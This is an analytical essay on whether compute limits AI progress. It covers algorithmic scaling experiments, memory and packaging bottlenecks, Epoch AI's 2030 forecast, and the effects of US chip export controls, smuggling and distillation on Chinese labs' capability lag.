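| Improvement | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each word is compared with only some earlier words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the network share stored information) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
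| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |

A gain below 1 means that the change made training less efficient. A group that could afford only the smaller model would probably have abandoned sparse attention, although Sanderson and colleagues estimate from published results that it can bring a gain of about 5 to 7. The lower of those figures comes from a model of about 95 million weights, so size alone does not explain the difference. (Multi-query attention mainly makes a finished model faster to run, so training tests were always likely to undervalue it.)

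These experiments are weak evidence about large models. The two models differ in size by only about a factor of two, and the team trained them for 50,000 steps, while full training would take about 600,000. Neither kind of attention beat the ordinary version even in the larger model. The improvements that Sanderson and colleagues classify as independent of compute also helped less in the larger model. The combined gain from layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster way of computing attention was 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one.

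Researchers do not necessarily need full-size experiments to spot an improvement that depends on scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), who worked on the Sanderson study, reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson says that people can run several small experiments and extrapolate, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Both points are compatible with the Transformer's history. A rising curve at modest scale was enough to reveal its advantage, but what counts as modest depends on the idea and has grown over time.

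### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A shortage of compute would delay new algorithms less if laboratories could make up for missing experiments by hiring more people. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily labour replaces compute (the elasticity of substitution), and the answer depends on which kind of compute research needs. Over the period, wages rose, the price of an operation fell, and the laboratories used far more compute per employee. If research depends on total compute, this looks like firms replacing an expensive input with a cheap one, and the estimate is 2.58. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to wages. If research depends on such experiments, the same spending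 suggests that laboratories bought them because they had no substitute, and the estimate is −0.10.

The estimates depend on an uncertain figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu could not observe it, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every laboratory spent a third as much compute on research as on training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10%. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but a change in the ratio over time would. The −0.10 estimate is particularly sensitive to this assumption, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments each firm could run never changed.

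The more optimistic estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of one, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

Work from 2026 has not settled how much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models what happens when AI systems take over research tasks from people, but leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments could stop progress. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence inconclusive and propose that laboratories randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets, then compare the results. That would be expensive. A cheaper alternative would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

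AI agents provide some early evidence because they make one kind of research labour very cheap. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' spending covered graphics chips as well as the agents themselves, so they could have paid for more experiments. They seem to have run out of good ideas before they ran out of compute, though the test relied on a single agent run.

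## Engineering estimates of which component runs short first

Statistics on past models treat compute as a single quantity, but it depends on processors, memory, cables and a power supply. To find out which of these will limit AI next, an analyst can estimate how much of each manufacturers produce, how much AI companies can get and how quickly output can grow. The analyst then converts the estimates to a common unit, such as finished AI chips a year, and the component with the lowest figure sets the limit.

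Suppose next year's supply of processors is enough for 40 million AI chips, electricity for 15 million, packaging for 12 million and memory for 10 million. The industry can then deploy 10 million chips, and extra packaging would not raise that number. If memory makers increase output by half, the total rises by only a fifth, to 12 million, because packaging becomes the limit.

All of these numbers are uncertain, so looking only at the best guess for each input makes the limit seem higher than it is. If each of four inputs has an 80% chance of being sufficient, and the chances are independent, there is only a 41% chance that all four will be.

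### Parts and lead times

The processor does the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms to sell, has about 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI. It prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can build. Memory makers use these machines too, so a shortage would affect both processors and memory chips.

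Nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that supply the processor with data, comes from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. A stack delivered 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 and delivers 2,048 in the 2026 generation (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Advanced packaging places the stacks and the processor side by side on a thin slice of silicon full of tiny wires, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

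A cluster also needs a network, because the chips that train a model have to keep exchanging results. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study from August 2024, considers an extreme case, an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre linking data centres across the United States. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each update of the model needs two trips, so a 300-day run allows about 240 million updates. If each update processes 60 million tokens, the run could reach 6 × 10^31 operations, over 100,000 times more than today's largest known run. The cables must also carry enough data, but companies can lay more fibre and buy more switches fairly easily.

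Electricity is harder to add. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when the study came out, needs about 1,700 watts including cooling and surrounding equipment, so a gigawatt runs about 590,000 of them. Epoch AI estimated that even if AI companies paid for all the new power supply themselves, it would cost only about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. The main obstacle is the time it takes to connect everything.

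| To get more of | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | TSMC nearly doubled its capacity during 2025 |
| Processors | A plant that TSMC announced in October 2026 should start production in the first half of 2028 |
| Memory | Plants under way in January 2026 should make a real difference from 2028 |
| Gas or solar power stations | Under two years |
| Electrical transformers | Up to two years |
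| Grid connection for a new power station | About five years on average in the US |
| Transmission lines | About ten years |

Epoch AI published the times for electrical equipment in 2024. UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) gives the date for TSMC's plant, and a TrendForce analyst gives the memory date in Mint's *The global memory-chip shortage will cost us all* (2026).

### Why memory speed can bind before arithmetic

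A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If it must read 100 gigabytes per token and the memory supplies 8 terabytes a second, one user gets at most:

8,000 GB per second / 100 GB per token = 80 tokens per second

The processor could go much faster. If each weight takes up one byte, 100 gigabytes holds 100 billion weights, and each needs one multiplication and one addition per token. A chip that performs 4 × 10^15 operations a second could do the arithmetic for 20,000 tokens a second. With a single user, it would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory.

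Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read the weights once and write a token for each user. But it also has to store a record of each user's conversation, called the key-value cache, and read each one separately. Suppose each cache takes 4 gigabytes. A chip with 288 gigabytes of memory, the amount on Nvidia's B300, then has room for the model and 47 caches. Reading all 288 gigabytes takes 36 milliseconds, so each user gets about 28 tokens a second. The chip produces about 1,300 tokens a second in total, which is under 7% of what its arithmetic would allow, so faster arithmetic would not increase its output.

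Using more chips adds their memory speeds together, but the chips then have to wait for one another. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Efficient LLM Inference* that eight chips running Llama 3 405B, a large open model, could give one user at most 86 tokens a second and 128 chips could give 776, so 16 times as many chips produced about nine times the speed. Reading from memory also adds to the electricity bill, because it uses about 100 times as much energy as reading data already on the processor, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

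Arithmetic can still be the limit. During training, and when a model reads a user's prompt, the chip handles many tokens in parallel and so does much more arithmetic each time it reads the weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, memory speed is the limit up to about 870 simultaneous users, and arithmetic beyond that. In practice, memory speed probably remains the limit with more users than that. When Epoch AI fitted its model to measured results, the chips reached 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed but only 30% of their advertised memory speed. The 30% figure includes time lost sending data between chips.

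Memory has increasingly been the limiting component for years. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022, the speed of Nvidia's chips at high-precision arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory speed rose 17-fold. Newer models also use memory more heavily, since many write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study asked whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That would lead to a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The study estimated how large a run each constraint would allow:

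| Constraint | Largest training run possible by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between and within chips | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI simulated these together, allowing for the likelihood that a boom in chips would bring a boom in power stations too. It concluded that the run was probably possible, and that electricity was likely to be the first limit, followed by chips.

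The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that, and training to last three times as long:

power needed = 27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) = about 6 GW

On the supply side, it projected 90 gigawatts for American data centres in 2030, with 60 used for work other than AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of the remaining 30 and use 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, for one training run.

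The 80% looks high. Epoch AI later estimated that training, experiments and serving users each took roughly a third of AI's electricity. If a company could spare only a third of its share for the run, the 8 gigawatts would fall to 3.3, well short of the 6 the run needs. The answer therefore depends heavily on how far a company would cut back its other work for several months.

Two years later, hardware supply has grown about as fast as the study projected. The study assumed that production of AI processors would grow by 30–100% a year and that new chips would become 44% faster each year. Together, these would multiply new computing capacity by 1.9 to 2.9 each year. Epoch AI has since measured a factor of about 2.5. TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year and exceeded that in 2025, when capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000.

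At the start of 2024, the world's AI chips were equivalent to 1.5 to 3.5 million H100s. By January 2026 the total had passed 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The 2030 run needs almost 20 million, a fifth of a world total of 100 million. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 100 million around the beginning of 2028. The study projected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the largest known one, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, already has about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI.

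Known training runs have not kept pace with the forecast as clearly. The largest on Epoch AI's list in 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That was well ahead of the forecast when the model came out in July 2025, but by mid-2026 the forecast had reached 8 × 10^26. Laboratories publish little about their training, so a larger run may have gone unreported.

The ranking of constraints has been less accurate, at least in the short term. In April 2025, Epoch AI repeated that companies would probably get enough chips and capital but might run short of power by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Mint reports that analysts that year also named electricity as the main obstacle for 2026 and hardly considered a memory shortage, but memory ran short first. The 2024 study had identified HBM and packaging as limits on chip production,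 and its ranking was for 2030, so it is too early to call that ranking wrong. But the study covered only the largest training run, and much of the pressure on memory comes from serving users, which the study treated mainly as a drain on the chips available for training.

### From packaging to memory

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. As TSMC expanded that capacity, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the limit. Export controls had cut off Chinese buyers, which freed some supply, but the American companies' demand grew fast enough to absorb it. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced processors to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

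Epoch AI bases this partly on how much of each component's supply AI already uses. In 2025 the four designers took over 90% of packaging and HBM but only about 12% of advanced processor production. They could in principle get about eight times as much processor production by outbidding phone and computer makers, but only about a ninth more packaging and HBM until somebody builds new capacity.

This reasoning works better for packaging than for HBM. Epoch AI compares the use of packaging with TSMC's estimated capacity, so idle production lines would lower the share. For HBM, it uses Micron's estimate of the market's value. Hardly anyone outside AI buys either product, so AI companies would account for over 90% of HBM sales even if large amounts of memory went unsold.

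Prices and profits are better evidence that memory is scarce. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for the company's new production lines and even its lithography machines, which suggests that they cannot get enough memory elsewhere.

SK hynix's statements about the future deserve more suspicion, because a memory maker gains when customers believe they must sign long contracts now. The company expects the shortage to last through 2030. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) reports the company's statement that demand for HBM is twice what it can deliver. But a customer who expects to receive half of an order has reason to order double. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars to $62B* (2026) quotes the company as saying its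 output is "effectively sold out" through 2029. That includes orders still under discussion, and signed long-term agreements cover only a little over half of capacity in 2027 and 2028.

Memory makers have also misjudged demand recently. Mint reports that Samsung slowed work on a new memory plant around the start of 2024 because sales were weak, then rushed to finish it in late 2025. If memory makers all build for a shortage that lasts until 2030 and AI spending falls, the new plants will produce a glut.

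Shortages are also hard to extrapolate because they attract rival suppliers. Some chip designers have turned to Intel for packaging. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has hinted that TSMC would help those customers if Intel could not supply enough. TSMC promises enough packaging capacity and plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

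### AI as the chip industry's leading customer

When Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two $500 gaming cards in 2012, AI researchers bought too few cards to affect the price. HBM also first reached buyers on a gaming card, AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, in 2015. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. High-performance computing includes more than AI, but AI is the main reason it has grown so large.

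AI has made memory scarce and raised graphics card prices sharply, and Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, sees little prospect of relief. One cause of the shortage is the manufacturing capacity that HBM uses. Micron's business chief explains in Sharma (2026), *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*, that making one bit of HBM means giving up about three bits of ordinary memory. If a plant that could make 100 units of ordinary memory switches 30 units of that capacity to HBM, it makes 70 units of ordinary memory and 10 of HBM. Micron has also stopped making its popular brand of memory for personal computers.

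Forecasting AI by watching other markets works less well than it used to. In 2008, gamers' demand determined the price of graphics cards, so a forecaster could extrapolate that price without guessing how AI would do. Today the price of an AI chip depends on how much AI companies spend, which depends on how well AI is doing. Anyone who predicts AI progress from chip prices therefore has to assume some of that progress first.

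Prices may rise instead of falling. According to Ma and Patterson, a gigabyte of HBM cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, because taller stacks are harder to make, while an older type of ordinary memory became cheaper until the shortage began. The bank Macquarie expects HBM prices to more than double in 2027 and estimates that memory of all kinds makes up about a third of spending on AI data centres, according to UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026). If all memory doubled in price and nothing else changed, a data centre would cost a third more and a dollar would buy a quarter less computing. That would cancel about nine months of progress at the recent rate of 49% a year.

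Forecasters can instead add up the planned output of memory plants under construction or on order. The TrendForce analyst in Mint points out that today's memory output comes from investments made three or four years ago, so the plants that will matter in 2028 should already be in one of those two groups. Their total planned output gives a fairly firm ceiling on supply for the next two years, but it is much less useful for predicting prices and almost useless for predicting supply in the 2030s.

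Other markets still matter to AI companies and robot makers. Phone and computer makers use most of the world's advanced processor capacity, and AI companies can bid for it. Robot makers depend on batteries and motors that are cheap because of demand from car and drone buyers.

### From scarce chips to slower progress

AI capability can't be predicted from chip production alone, partly because the companies at the frontier use only part of the world's supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If chip production had stopped growing that year, the three could still have tripled their computing by outbidding everyone else. A chip shortage can therefore constrain the industry as a whole for some time before it slows progress in the best models.

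Engineers can also use less of whatever is scarce. Kimi K2.6 compresses its record of each conversation, which roughly quadruples one part of the arithmetic but greatly reduces the data that the chip has to read. This helps when processors are waiting for memory. A small model can also guess the next few tokens and have the large model check them all at once, which Epoch AI estimates multiplies a system's total output by 1.6 to 2.

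Gains of this kind are one reason a count of operations can understate what chips deliver. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Tracking only the number of operations would have missed more than a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Some proposed substitutes would change which parts are needed. Ma and Patterson suggest stacking flash memory, the kind that stores photos on a phone, in the same way as HBM, which would hold about ten times as much data as HBM does. Flash is slow to start reading and wears out when a computer rewrites it often, so it could hold a model's weights, which stay the same, but not the constantly changing record of a conversation.

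Demand for tokens may outgrow supply. Epoch AI roughly estimated in May 2026 that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. This gap would likely lead to higher prices and rationing, and Anthropic has already reduced what customers can use at busy times. Many users could switch to smaller models, which improve quickly, so they might notice little loss of capability. A shortage would threaten progress more directly if laboratories took chips away from experiments to serve paying customers.

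Money could also run short before any component does. *AI data centers* reports Epoch AI's June 2026 projection that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash coming in from their businesses in the third quarter. The companies can borrow the difference, but only while lenders expect AI to be profitable. Expensive memory makes this worse because companies can buy fewer chips with a fixed budget, even when factories could supply more.

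## Chip restrictions on China as a test of whether compute is the limit

Since 2022, US export controls have restricted Chinese laboratories' access to the best AI chips, while American laboratories have kept buying them. This is closer to an experiment than a worldwide shortage of chips or memory, where nobody can see how AI would have developed without the shortage. China has plenty of skilled researchers and electricity, so if compute limits AI, Chinese models should fall behind.

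The chip restrictions have serious faults as an experiment. Nobody assigned laboratories at random to the restricted and unrestricted groups, and American firms already led in language models when the controls began. American laboratories also help Chinese ones unintentionally, because anyone can read their papers and train on their models' answers. And Chinese companies kept getting restricted chips despite the controls.

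### Controls with gaps

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a slightly weaker chip that fell just under the limit. *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* reports that the US government took about a year to ban the H800, and that Chinese companies stockpiled it in the meantime. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose cheap models alarmed American investors in January 2025, said it had trained on H800s. It had also acquired at least 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips by 2021, before the restrictions began.

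In December 2024 the controls were extended to cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By then Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, according to Epoch AI, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

The United States then loosened its policy somewhat. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows licensed sales of some chips if shipments to China stay below half of those to American customers. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* explains that Washington has approved Nvidia's H200 for sale, but Beijing has in effect blocked imports to push companies towards domestic chips. Part of China's present chip shortage therefore results from Beijing's own policy.

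Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for data centres outside the United States that give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s. Operators who already do this have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

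### Memory limits Huawei's output

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI estimated the electricity supply from the size of the cooling equipment in satellite pictures, and the chips from Huawei's sales. Electricity is not the main obstacle in China, but Huawei's chips use it less efficiently, so a Chinese data centre would do about 40% as much computing as an American one with the same power.

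Huawei should make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million, by Epoch AI's estimate. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so its output amounts to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, a ratio of about 26 to 1. The memory in Huawei's chips shows where the shortage is:

| Huawei chip | Source of its memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
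| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half the chips have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Huawei sells these for reading users' prompts, the part of the work that slow memory affects least. Processors are less scarce than HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of processor dies a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei's Ascend chips. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a generation of HBM that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of it works, according to Hindustan Times.

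Epoch AI also asked how much Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, and divided the gap with Nvidia into two factors, the amount of usable memory and the computing that each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

2026: 73 × 2.7 = about 200

2028: 11 × 9 = about 100

On a logarithmic scale, memory accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026, but about half in 2028. More memory will help Huawei less by then because Nvidia's processors are improving faster than Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home in 2028, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's.

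### What DeepSeek did with weaker chips

The H800 did arithmetic for neural networks as fast as the H100, but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, describes how its engineers worked around this. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and they had it send each token to experts on at most four machines to limit traffic between them. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, and did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are quicker to multiply and to move. The training run used 2,048 chips for 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments.

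V3 is good evidence that clever software can make up for slow connections between chips, but much weaker evidence that it can make up for missing compute, because the H800 had lost little of its arithmetic speed. Many people nonetheless took V3 as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

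DeepSeek has had more trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips. It tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* reports that Huawei later said Ascend chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the lighter version of a model released in April 2026. In December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run models on Ascend. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports that Ascend 950 chips already handle large-scale user traffic for V4.1-Flash.

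Serving users is easier than training, because a data centre can divide users among many small groups of chips, while a large training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. There is no evidence yet that a Chinese laboratory has trained a model near the frontier entirely on Chinese chips.

### How far Chinese models trail

A capability lag is the time between an American model's release and the release of a Chinese model that does equally well, and its length depends on the test. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. NDTV reports a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute between China's best open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian researcher, compared results on public tests with results on tests whose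 questions are secret. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla used METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a joint US-UK assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026.

| Measure | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
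| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Public tests | Up to mid-2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Secret tests | Up to mid-2026 | 8 to 10 |
| METR task length, all open models | Up to September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Hacking ability | Kimi K3 | About 6 |

The secret tests deserve the most weight, since developers can tune a model, knowingly or not, to questions they have seen. Release dates also understate the Chinese lag, because American firms often hold back their best models for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lag for this reason. Still, no measure shows the lag growing steadily between 2023 and the autumn of 2026, although four years of controls ought to have had some effect by then if they were working as intended.

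The gap looked wider in late November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In Mozilla's September report, the best open model was only three points behind. The new rule on rented chips cannot explain the wider gap, because it came too late to affect either model. Between the two reports, Artificial Analysis changed its tests and the American laboratories released stronger models.

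### Turning a compute gap into months

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the week of Kimi K3's release, argued that China can close the gap quickly whatever the US government does. If laboratories with a small fraction of the chips are only half a year behind, compute can hardly be decisive.

This argument compares a ratio with a length of time, and the frontier moves so fast that even a large ratio corresponds to a fairly short time. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. From the past relationship between compute and capability, it calculates that this alone should produce a lag of about 13 months. That implies that the frontier advances each year by as much as a 13-fold increase in compute would bring,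 from better algorithms and bigger budgets together:

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(13)

A compute ratio of 16 gives a lag of 13 months. A lag of seven months corresponds to a ratio of about 4.5, so Chinese laboratories are doing as well as if they had three or four times their actual compute. But even if compute were decisive, we should expect a lag of months rather than years.

The formula assumes that a given ratio has the same effect at every scale. If the best algorithms help most with large amounts of compute, as the comparison of LSTMs with Transformers suggested, the side with less compute would lose more than the formula implies.

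### Copied answers, smuggled chips and rented ones

The Institute for Progress attributes about 6.5 of the missing months to distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, estimates in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that the lag could almost double without distillation. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic has reported that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

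Distillation, or training on another model's answers, partly substitutes for a developer's own compute. American firms now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and learns from what worked. A developer who trains on the resulting answers gets much of the benefit without running the failed attempts. A small lag achieved this way would not show that frontier capability requires little compute, because an American laboratory has already done the computing.

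Nobody knows how much of the lag distillation removes. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the effect of the known campaigns very mixed, and Brookings points to original Chinese research that American researchers recognise. DeepSeek devised a compressed form of the record a model keeps of each conversation, which saves scarce memory. Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture. The White House says Moonshot used banned chips in Thailand and data taken from American laboratories, and both explanations could be partly right.

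Better algorithms are a weaker explanation than they first appear, because an efficiency gain shortens the lag only if it stays in China for a while. American laboratories can copy published Chinese ideas and have more compute to look for their own.

Chinese laboratories have also had more chips than the controls were meant to allow. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because the estimate depends on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected. For 2026, the Institute for Progress estimates that rented computing makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips a fifth.

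If smuggling and renting both ended overnight and every laboratory lost the same share of its compute, China would keep about 55% of its total. The American advantage would grow by a factor of 1.8, which adds a little under three months to the lag under the formula. On these estimates, distillation has helped China about twice as much as smuggling and renting together. Anthropic expects a much larger effect from restrictions. It argues in a policy paper that acting against both chip evasion and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it has an interest in the matter because it competes with the laboratories it wants to restrict.

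### What 2027 could show

Individual companies differ widely from the average, and these differences make the November rule a better test than the earlier controls. Moonshot rents its computing and prefers overseas providers. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, it expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. One source said capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, by contrast, are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

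If compute is the limit, Moonshot should fall behind first, and the companies with stockpiles later, once their chips are too few or too old. If Moonshot keeps pace on secret tests with little rented computing, or if a company trains a frontier-level model using only Ascend chips and no outputs from American models, that would be strong evidence that ideas and data matter more. A delay at Moonshot alone would be harder to interpret, since a small unprofitable company could also be delayed by a lack of money.

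American laboratories began to block distillation more effectively at about the same time, which makes the effect of the chip restrictions harder to isolate. Z.ai, another Beijing laboratory, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One source told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. The timing of releases may help to separate the two causes. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that losing American outputs mainly affects the later stage of training, which refines a model and produces its interim updates, while losing rented chips affects the huge first stage behind each flagship. Slow updates with flagships on schedule would therefore suggest that the loss of distillation was the cause, while late flagships with regular updates would suggest a shortage of compute.

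AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models, partly because he thinks a company that imitates can keep closing in on the leader but will struggle to overtake it. If ByteDance obeys the ban and still keeps up with rivals that distil, distillation probably matters less than the Institute for Progress thinks. ByteDance's chip stockpile could also explain why it kept up, so the fairest comparison is with Alibaba and Tencent.

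Analysts also need to know how much computing the rule removes. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters supply about a third of the Chinese computing suitable for training the most advanced models. It also estimates that blocking each tenth of this rented computing would set China's supply back a little over a month by the end of 2028. But the rule has an exemption for computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, which officials could interpret loosely, and it does not yet cover data centres inside the United States. If licences are easy to get or middlemen hide the real customer, an unchanged lag would show only that the restriction failed.

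Even a restriction that works takes years to have a visible effect, because laboratories keep using the chips they have and can protect training by giving users less computing power. Capability tests do not detect that kind of shortage. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that in 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 topped rankings of open models while customers complained that it was slow.

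The effect of restrictions would also take time to show because the gap in chips builds up gradually. If China's stock of chips stopped growing today while America's grew 2.5-fold a year, the American advantage would be 2.5 times its current size after one year and almost 16 times after three. By the formula above, the freeze would add just over four months to the lag in the first year and 13 months by the end of the third. Existing measures of the lag differ by about four months, so the effect of even a complete freeze could go undetected for a year.

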